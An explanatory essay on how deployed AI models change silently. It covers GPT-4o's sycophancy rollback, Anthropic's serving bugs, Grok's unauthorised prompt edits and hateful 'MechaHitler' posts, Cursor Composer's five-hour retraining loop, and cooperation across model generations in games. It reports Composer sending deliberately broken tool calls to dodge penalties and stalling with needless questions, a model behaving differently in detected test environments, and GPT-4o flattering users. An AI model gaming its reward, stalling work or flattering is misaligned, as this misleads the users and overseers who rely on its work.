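On Sunday, April 27, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. OpenAI's May 2 account discusses only the latest update. If Altman was right that an earlier one had contributed, the restored model may still have been somewhat sycophantic.

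OpenAI did change the prompt as a quick repair, as people who blamed it said. But the repair's success didn't show that the old prompt had caused the flattery, because a new instruction can suppress a tendency that comes from the weights. Two pieces of evidence against the prompt theory were public by April 29. OpenAI was replacing the whole model a day after changing the prompt, which it wouldn't have needed to do if the prompt had been the only fault. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the affair, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The old prompt may still have made the flattery worse, as McLaughlin's remark suggests.

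The Algorithmic Bridge came closer to identifying which layer of the system had changed, but it was further off about OpenAI's motive. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it told its raters to reward flattery. Ordinary users had given the feedback by pressing buttons, and OpenAI had misjudged what their approval would teach the model.

OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively, because it expected a fairly subtle change, and that its release notes contained too little detail. It promised to tell users about future changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to list known limitations with incremental updates. It also said it would test for sycophancy, allow bad behaviour to block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since launch,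 all under the name GPT-4o.

### Claude and the suspicion of deliberate degradation

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse and less consistent answers. Many suspected that Anthropic was cutting quality to save money. One theory was that it served compressed versions of its models during the day, when demand was high. On September 9, Anthropic confirmed in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that it had found and fixed two bugs. It also denied ever degrading quality intentionally, "as a result of demand or other factors", and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

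Eight days later, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which describes three faults that occurred in the infrastructure that serves the models, while the models' weights stayed the same.

From August 5, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the misrouted share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Two colleagues could therefore have different experiences of Claude and disagree about whether it had got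 worse.

**Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of some English replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

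Anthropic's software saved time by using an approximate search to find the most probable candidates for the next token. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of these, but a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made it drop the most probable one. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent and "Lyon" 6 per cent, with 4 per cent for everything else. If the search drops "Paris", the chance of "Lyon" rises to 60 per cent, even though the model's weights still favour the right answer.

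A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug without Anthropic's knowledge. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the fault it was written for. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company then switched to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient.

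Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to failed conversations, especially ones users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change. The compiler bug could appear or vanish depending on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might fail once and work the next time. Because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, the reports didn't point to any single cause.

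The users who complained were right that something was wrong. There is no evidence that Anthropic lowered the quality on purpose, but its wish to save computing time contributed, because it used the approximate search for speed. The suspicion about busy hours may also have had an innocent basis, since heavier traffic can change how many requests a server handles together, which can affect the rounding in its calculations. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that such differences in serving could move one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent, though this doesn't show that answers get worse at busy times.

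Users could have compared Claude's answers from Anthropic with those from Amazon and Google, which also sell access to the model. Neither the corrupted output nor the dropped tokens affected those two platforms, and the routing error affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Good answers there and bad ones from Anthropic would have been evidence against a change in the weights. They wouldn't have ruled out deliberate cost-cutting, which Anthropic could have limited to its own servers. The stray Thai characters were better evidence of an accident, because a company secretly cutting costs would try to avoid such a visible symptom, though crude compression can also produce strange output.

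Users had similar suspicions about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions, that an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering, and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. This time the cause was the three changes to the wrapper: lower reasoning effort, lost working memory and an instruction to be brief.

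Anthropic again wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but the company had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort after its tests showed "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits. A message inside the product explained the change, and users could restore the old setting, though most kept the new one. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. Anyone who had read the message could have correctly explained part of the decline and tested that explanation by raising the effort again.

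No such message could have warned users about the memory bug, because Anthropic didn't know about it. The bug also seems to have used up customers' allowances faster. When the program discarded old reasoning, it could no longer reuse stored work from the previous turn and had to reprocess more text. Customers appeared to be paying more for a worse product, which is also how deliberate cost-cutting would have looked to them. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most of the sessions where its staff might have seen it.

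The instruction to be brief, which limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 words in a final answer, had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. None of the three changes affected programs that called Claude directly through the API, so developers could have traced the problem to Claude Code by running the same task there and through the API.

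### Grok and its instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users had asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name.

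Many people assumed that somebody had told Grok to talk about "white genocide". The subheading of 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes language models as "reflections of the people who program them". Grok had suddenly begun raising the subject whatever the question, which supported the suspicion because a crude instruction would have that effect.

Two days later, xAI confirmed that someone had edited the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the edit was unauthorised, broke internal policy and bypassed the review process. It didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved change to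 the prompt.

So the suspicion of a deliberate change was right, at least about the person who made it. The public evidence doesn't show whether anyone senior approved it. For someone deciding whether to rely on Grok, xAI's explanation is only partly reassuring, because it means one person could alter the bot's public statements overnight, and this had now happened twice.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to block changes that hadn't been reviewed, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. When Grok changed again in July, outsiders could inspect the published prompts.

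Over the weekend of July 4, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Fortune (2025), the instruction applied only to claims Grok could substantiate, and xAI also told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Observers looked to the published prompt for an explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, linked the posts to the new instruction, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI had removed it on July 8.

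On July 11, xAI gave a different explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that an update to code that feeds into the bot had restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7, and that they stayed active for 16 hours. By removing lines and rerunning the bot, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three of the instructions. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. A bot with these instructions would add hate speech to a thread already full of it.

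This explanation fits the replies in hateful threads better than the rest, which included Nazi references that nobody had prompted, according to Engadget. Musk offered two other explanations that week. On July 9, he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. On July 12, according to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. These accounts can all be partly true. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered online text and that xAI's changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it.

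If xAI's account is correct, observers were right to blame the system prompt and even identified the right theme, but they picked the wrong line. They could hardly have found the right one, which was about offending the politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that this line had never been there. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public version could differ from the one in use. An incomplete record can mislead readers more than no record, because they may stop looking once they find a plausible cause in it.

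Publishing Grok's system prompt worked better a few days later, when Willison could link to the exact change xAI had made in response to complaints about the new Grok 4. Users had noticed that it sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler" and searched for Musk's opinions when they asked for its own. xAI explained that Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme, and that when users asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The change included an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

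By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI had published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, as well as text it adds to developers' requests. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month but none to these prompts since November 18, 2025. Ten months without a change to any prompt would be unusual for a chatbot, so the public copy is probably out of date again.

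### Telling one cause from another

Some users asked the chatbot itself for an explanation. In May, the broadcaster CNBC asked Grok whether it had instructions to promote "white genocide". Grok denied it and said its purpose was to give factual answers, but it told other users that its prompt instructed it to accept the claim as real. A model can read its current prompt, but it can also invent an explanation that suits the question, and it normally cannot observe its retraining or the servers it runs on.

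A better method is to change one layer and keep the others fixed. The New York Times did this with Grok, as The Decoder reports. Its reporters used Grok's API to test system prompts that xAI had used at different times, asking 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but answered when given the July version. This is good evidence that the published instructions affected Grok's political answers, but it can't show what the unpublished ones did on July 8.

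The same method could have tested the theory that the prompt caused GPT-4o's flattery. Anyone with API access could have given the leaked prompt to an older snapshot of GPT-4o. If the old snapshot had also flattered users, the prompt would have been enough to explain the change. If it had answered normally, the new weights would have been the most likely cause.

There is also a partial test for secret compression. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log-probabilities from a single request can reveal whether a model uses 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Each format can represent only certain values, so the method looks for the format whose values match the returned log-probabilities. But it relies on the model's final scores, which might not reveal compression deeper inside the model. Claude's users couldn't have used the test in August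 2025 because Anthropic's API didn't return log-probabilities.

Even people who run their own tests can mistake chance for an update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report a small trial in which a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure. Yet they found that identical prompts sometimes passed every check in one run and failed in another, so the one failure on the second day could easily have been chance.

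## Cursor's Composer, a coding agent retrained every few hours

Composer is a coding agent from the company Cursor. It works inside Cursor's code editor, where it reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor retrains the agent on its customers' reactions and replaces its weights as often as every five hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each eventually say on which days their chatbots had changed, but a similar account of Composer might have to list several changes a day.

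### The five-hour loop

Composer models also learn in simulated sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the company took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code and then set it tasks in close copies of the environment that customers use. But a programmer's computer is much easier to copy than the programmer, who may lose patience or reject an edit for a reason that no test covers. Federico Cassano of Cursor also says, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, and then behaves differently than in production.

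Real-time RL (reinforcement learning) avoids both problems by using customers' own sessions. One cycle goes like this:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to customers who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions. Most tasks are short, so the response to an edit usually comes within an hour.
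3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards. The post doesn't give the full formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits that the model makes.
4. From the rewards, Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
5. It tests the new checkpoint for signs that anything has got significantly worse. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
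6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write the quantity that Cursor maximises for Tab as

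J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], with a drawn from π_θ

where θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the model's action and R for the reward. E is an average over the actions that the current model, π_θ, would choose. The training data must therefore come from the current model, because reactions to an older one estimate a different average.

Suppose users complain that a checkpoint explains every edit at too much length, and the next update makes the explanations shorter. If Cursor used the same complaints for the update after that, it would shorten the explanations again, even though they were already brief. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

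Trainers can partly correct for data that came from an older version of the model. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) weights each example by the current model's probability of giving the reply, divided by the old model's. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, the example counts for a fifth as much. With one training method, reusing conversations for up to 25 updates improved the results, but reusing them for longer made training unstable. Cursor avoids most of the problem by collecting new data for every cycle.

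### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested real-time RL on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among Auto users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent.

The post doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, which matters most for the complaints. If users had been dissatisfied 10 per cent of the time, a relative fall would reduce that to 9.7 per cent, while a fall in percentage points would reduce it to 6.9 per cent. The post also omits the number of users, the length of the test and the margin of error.

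The results suggest that customers preferred the retrained model, though the measures are indirect. A bad edit can stay in the code because nobody has found the bug yet, and people may complain less because they have stopped trying to correct the agent. Cursor probably built its rewards from similar signals, which would give its test the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. None of the three figures measures whether a checkpoint behaves like the one before it, which is what a counterpart would most want to know.

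### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one −1. A task with a 30 per cent chance of success then scores −0.4 on average. A broken call never reaches the training data, so it effectively scores 0. The penalties make the model less likely to make a genuine attempt at such tasks and more likely to do anything else, including make broken calls. The habit can therefore grow even though broken calls are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, they would then score −1, which is worse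 than the −0.4 average for a genuine attempt.

A counterpart would see the agent use its tools well on easy jobs and badly on hard ones. Most people would blame a lack of ability or a faulty tool. A more suspicious counterpart, noticing that the same call worked on easier jobs, might conclude the agent was failing on purpose. Jackson and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke the calls "deliberately". But the arithmetic can produce this habit without any plan by the model, and Jackson and colleagues publish no model reasoning that shows one. Even a plan to avoid penalties would not mean the agent was hostile to its user. The habit came from a data-cleaning rule, and a user might have avoided it by splitting a hard job into easier ones.

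### Needless clarifying questions

Cursor's reward also penalised bad edits but had no penalty for writing no code, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. On the same invented scale, a question scores 0, so asking scores higher on average than editing whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good.

Cursor wants the model to ask some clarifying questions, because a good programmer also asks when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which the post doesn't explain, the incentive to avoid edits persisted however rarely the model made them. The share of replies with edits was falling steeply when Cursor noticed and changed the reward to stabilise it.

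Another agent that gives Composer small jobs and is used to getting code back might start getting questions instead. It might decide that Composer has become more careful, that its own requests have become unclear, or that Composer is stalling. If it decided Composer was stalling and put less effort into its requests, each edit would become riskier and Composer would ask even more questions. A better response would be to answer one question completely and see whether an edit follows. A partner that was only being careful should then make the edit, while one with Composer's habit might ask something else.

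A habit like this can also grow in steps too small for a test to detect. If each new checkpoint edited 1 per cent less often than the last, the editing rate would fall by 29 per cent over a week of about 34 five-hour cycles, but comparing each checkpoint with the one before it would show almost no change. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed one from the previous week would reveal the decline.

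Jackson and colleagues think that cheating is a bigger risk in real-time RL than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but in real-time RL, customers who want working code will object, and Cursor can treat each exploit as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for broken calls and needless questions, which annoy people, but less so for faults that people enjoy, such as the flattery that users' ratings encouraged in GPT-4o. Cursor doesn't say how long the broken calls or needless questions lasted, or how many customers encountered them.

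Simulated training also produces odd habits. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using every tool except the terminal. Cursor adds rewards to discourage such habits when they appear.

### Composer's successors and a change of name

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, announced changes to the model's communication style and to how much effort it puts into a task, and noted that existing benchmarks don't measure these well. Cursor also changed how it taught the model to use tools. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, when the model made a wrong tool call, the trainers showed it a text hint about better ones and then trained it on the corrected output. Unlike a penalty alone, this method shows the model what to do instead.

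Grok 4.5 came out in July. Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data included trillions of tokens of customers' work with code and agents. It describes reinforcement learning in constructed environments but doesn't mention the five-hour loop. It also says that the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Such contamination also makes a benchmark less useful for checking whether a new checkpoint has got worse.

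Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 on July 8 (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026). The company promised to keep offering Composer 2.5, but by early November the model menu on its website listed only Grok. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs, or for which model.

SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and on November 30 the editor became Grok Build. It kept its agent harness, the control code around the model, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX already had a terminal coding tool called Grok Build. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), that tool now uses Cursor's harness but has kept its old interface. The editor's users therefore got much the same agent under a new name, while the terminal tool's users got different control code under the name they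 already knew.

### How widespread learning from live use is

Few companies have publicly described a production system that adjusts its weights this way. Behdin and colleagues discuss two. Cursor Tab went through an update cycle every one and a half to two hours, and users saw 21 per cent fewer suggestions but accepted them 28 per cent more often. The other system, which isn't a language model, belongs to the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft has used reinforcement learning since 2021 to match drivers with passengers, and updates the system from the results of its matches. It credits the system with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. xAI may be another case. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a retailer's blog post that relies on statements by Musk, describes weekly updates from real-world use. Behdin and colleagues write that most providers of language models still train on fixed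 data and release a new model every few months.

Small teams can build the basic machinery. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with Continue, an open-source code editor. If the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the editor reports a success. If the user does something else, or nothing for ten seconds, it reports a failure. (Someone who stops to think for eleven seconds therefore teaches the model that its suggestion was bad.)

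Fallah and colleagues propose offering this kind of continual learning as a service (CLaaS). An operator would change one line of code to send its agent's requests to a server that trains the model while answering them. The server keeps recent conversations and their scores, uses them to train a small add-on to the model's weights, and loads the new add-on without stopping. The operator could not tell from the agent's code that the model had changed.

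They tested a prototype on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It had to follow complicated rules in its system prompt while another model, which adapted as Qwen improved, tried to talk it out of them. On scenarios already used in training, Qwen succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time without any learning, 24.1 per cent with examples from earlier conversations in its prompt, and 75.2 per cent with the best method of updating its weights. On scenarios it had yet to reach, it succeeded 28.3 per cent of the time with examples in the prompt and 61.2 per cent with updated weights. Updating the weights also caused about half as much forgetting of earlier scenarios.

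Scores aren't always available in ordinary use, and Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, describe a way to do without them. Their model plays a game, reads the text that comes back, such as a message that it has hit a wall, and writes down general lessons. A copy of the model with these notes in its prompt then acts as the teacher. Training adjusts the weights of the original, which doesn't see the notes, to reduce

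D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x) )

averaged over the tokens of its replies. Here x is the game so far and e is the notes. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of token probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same. The model ends up behaving as if it had the notes in front of it. In two simple puzzle games whose rules it had to discover, it won more often after each round, and by the third round one model's replies were about 70 per cent of their original length. Dong and colleagues haven't shown that this works with real customers.

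### Agents that learn while their weights stay fixed

An agent can also learn by keeping notes and reading them later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, argue that updating weights is impractical for many organisations, because each update needs computing equipment, risks making the model forget things and requires new safety tests. Their company sells a memory system, Spark, in which an agent stores short rules of the form "when this happens, do that". Other systems they describe instead store skills, such as code or written procedures, that the agent can reuse and revise.

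They tested Spark on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. An agent using Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it learned the correct steps after a failure. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Because the agents repeated the same tasks, the results are stronger evidence that they could use an earlier correction than of how well they would handle new problems.

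The memory also worked when a different model read it. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from rules that Claude had collected, and Claude gained 6.6 from Mistral's. An operator could replace an agent's model and still keep some of the agent's behavior. If the packaging firm's sales agent had stored the rule "when a customer asks for a price, hold it for two days", the new model might have kept holding prices.

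*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compared learning through notes with learning through weight updates. The researchers gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one code library or querying one database, and scored its work on each task before it could learn from that task. The model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time without learning and 49.4 per cent with its earlier attempts in its prompt. Adding weight updates raised this only to 51.6 per cent.

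Fallah and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, probably because their task was very different. Tasks that share a database have common facts that notes can supply, such as where the customer records are. There are fewer facts worth writing down about an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that agents relying on past attempts looked fewer things up and often skipped checks that the current task needed. Adding weight updates restored some of the checking. A sales agent that relied on past orders, for example, could learn to stop checking the stock database after finding enough stock for twenty orders in a row, and might then promise boxes that the warehouse didn't have.

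### What a version number still identifies

A 30-day month could include 144 five-hour cycles, all under the name Composer 1.5. Jackson and colleagues disclosed the practice but don't mention a public name or date for each checkpoint. Such updates are silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, even though Cursor has announced that they happen. A monitor wouldn't help much, because it would detect a change at almost every check without showing which changes mattered.

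If the packaging firm's provider updated its model this often, the sales agent could be updated nine or ten times between its broken quote on Tuesday and its short delivery on Thursday. The eight months of good service before that would have come from more than a thousand checkpoints, so the purchasing agent couldn't blame a single new version or ask for a single old one.

One name can also refer to different agents at the same time. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, so two customers might one day use different weights under the same name. Two firms running the same snapshot can already get different behaviour from it if their agents' memories contain different notes.

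Shared memory creates the reverse problem, because one agent's rule can change the behaviour of every agent connected to the store, whatever model each one uses. Spark also removes old rules, settles conflicts between rules and combines several into new ones without human involvement. An agent might therefore behave differently from one day to the next, even if it did no work in between and nobody changed its model or instructions. A notice written for occasional releases would not cover most of these changes.

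### The case for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that agents should keep learning wherever they still receive a useful measure of success after deployment. They make an exception for problems that a fixed agent can master, such as checkers, which researchers have solved. Most agents work in a world that is too complex to learn in advance and keeps changing. Some changes come from the agent's own actions, as when Lyft sends a driver across town and leaves fewer cars in the area the driver left. Demand, laws and software change for reasons outside the agent's control. People also change what they want from the agent, and situations arise that nobody anticipated in training. Behdin and colleagues think freezing the agent only postpones the problem until the next retraining.

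Cursor's argument about the limits of simulation supports this, as do the gains at Tab and Lyft. But the figures that Behdin and colleagues cite are better evidence for learning from real use than for learning indefinitely. To separate the two effects, a company would have to compare an agent that keeps learning with one that learned from the same live data for a while and then stayed fixed.

Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive trials, switching between matching systems, before using the new one everywhere. Those trials protected Lyft and the people using its service, but an outside agent that deals with a continual learner usually has no comparable way to test it.

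The argument for continual learning also applies to the outside purchasing agent. If the sales agent keeps changing, so does the purchasing agent's environment, which gives its operator a reason to let it keep learning. If both agents were retrained every five hours, each would be training on how the other behaved a checkpoint or two earlier.

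## Cooperation in repeated games across model generations

The change from one named generation of a model to another can be large, unlike the change between Composer's five-hour checkpoints, which users might hardly notice. Researchers have used repeated games to measure how a change of generation affects cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 economic games. The study covers 51,906 trials, each a complete game that usually lasts ten rounds, and 826,990 decisions.

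### How the games worked

In every round, the prompt contained the rules and payoffs in ordinary sentences, the total number of rounds, a list of all earlier moves and their payoffs, and a request for the model's next choice. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model couldn't choose an option just because it was called "cooperate". Affonso used no system prompt.

Ten of the 38 games tested cooperation. Four were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the standard one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In others, players paid into a shared fund or harvested a resource that collapsed if they took too much. A model's cooperation rate is its average over all ten games. (Affonso sometimes labels it a prisoner's dilemma rate, which is misleading.)

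Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against programs with fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection. They played each pairing five times in each game. The other nine models, which were more expensive, played only against the programs, once in each game.

This makes it hard to compare models across the two groups, because most models cooperate more when their partner does. Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move in 72 per cent of its turns, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 50 per cent. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of moves and responded to each kind as it usually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time instead of 40. Opus would still be well ahead, but by less than the published gap of 32 points.

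### Cooperation by model version

| Family | Cooperation rate, oldest model first | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | Fixed strategies |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
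| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% | Fixed strategies |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9% | Fixed strategies |
| Anthropic Opus | Opus 4.5 70.4%, Opus 4.6 71.5% | Fixed strategies |

Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Size alone seems to matter a good deal, since GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1 Mini, from the same generation. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation still fell about eightfold.

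The paper also warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". This is wrong. Defection rises from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, so it slightly less than doubles. (A model that already defects half the time couldn't do so even three times as often.)

Cooperation did not decline steadily across OpenAI's larger models. Affonso suggests that GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5 Mini because it is bigger, but GPT-5.3 was also one of the expensive models and its cooperation rate was only 23 per cent. Google's Flash models became much more cooperative with each generation, while its Pro model's cooperation rate fell by 20 points between versions 3 and 3.1. Each Pro figure comes from about 60 trials, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. So a buyer who extrapolated from either company's earlier models could easily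 have been wrong about how cooperative the next one would be.

These are all named releases, not silent updates, but a counterpart who sees only the sales agent's name can't tell the difference.

### The last round

Because the models knew when each game would end, Affonso could also see what they did when nobody could punish them afterwards. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about points should defect. If both players expect that, cooperating in the round before gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People don't follow it strictly, and according to Affonso they typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds.

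| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. The figures fit both explanations. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine, as it would if it kept responding to its partner's previous move and ignored the approaching end of the game.

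Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of every trial. A partner that didn't know the game was about to end might well suspect that the model had been updated, although the same model had played all ten rounds. A business equivalent would be a supplier's agent that honours its quotes until the final week of a contract.

Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate overall, but Sonnet 4.6 cooperated almost twice as often in the last round. The average rates of Anthropic's expensive models stayed between 69 and 71.5 per cent, but a counterpart could still have noticed the difference between the two Sonnet models near the end of a deal.

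### A replication with successor models

In a second line of research, models write a complete strategy in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies with instructions to be aggressive, 25 to be cooperative and 25 to be neutral. ChatGPT-4o then turned them all into computer programs.

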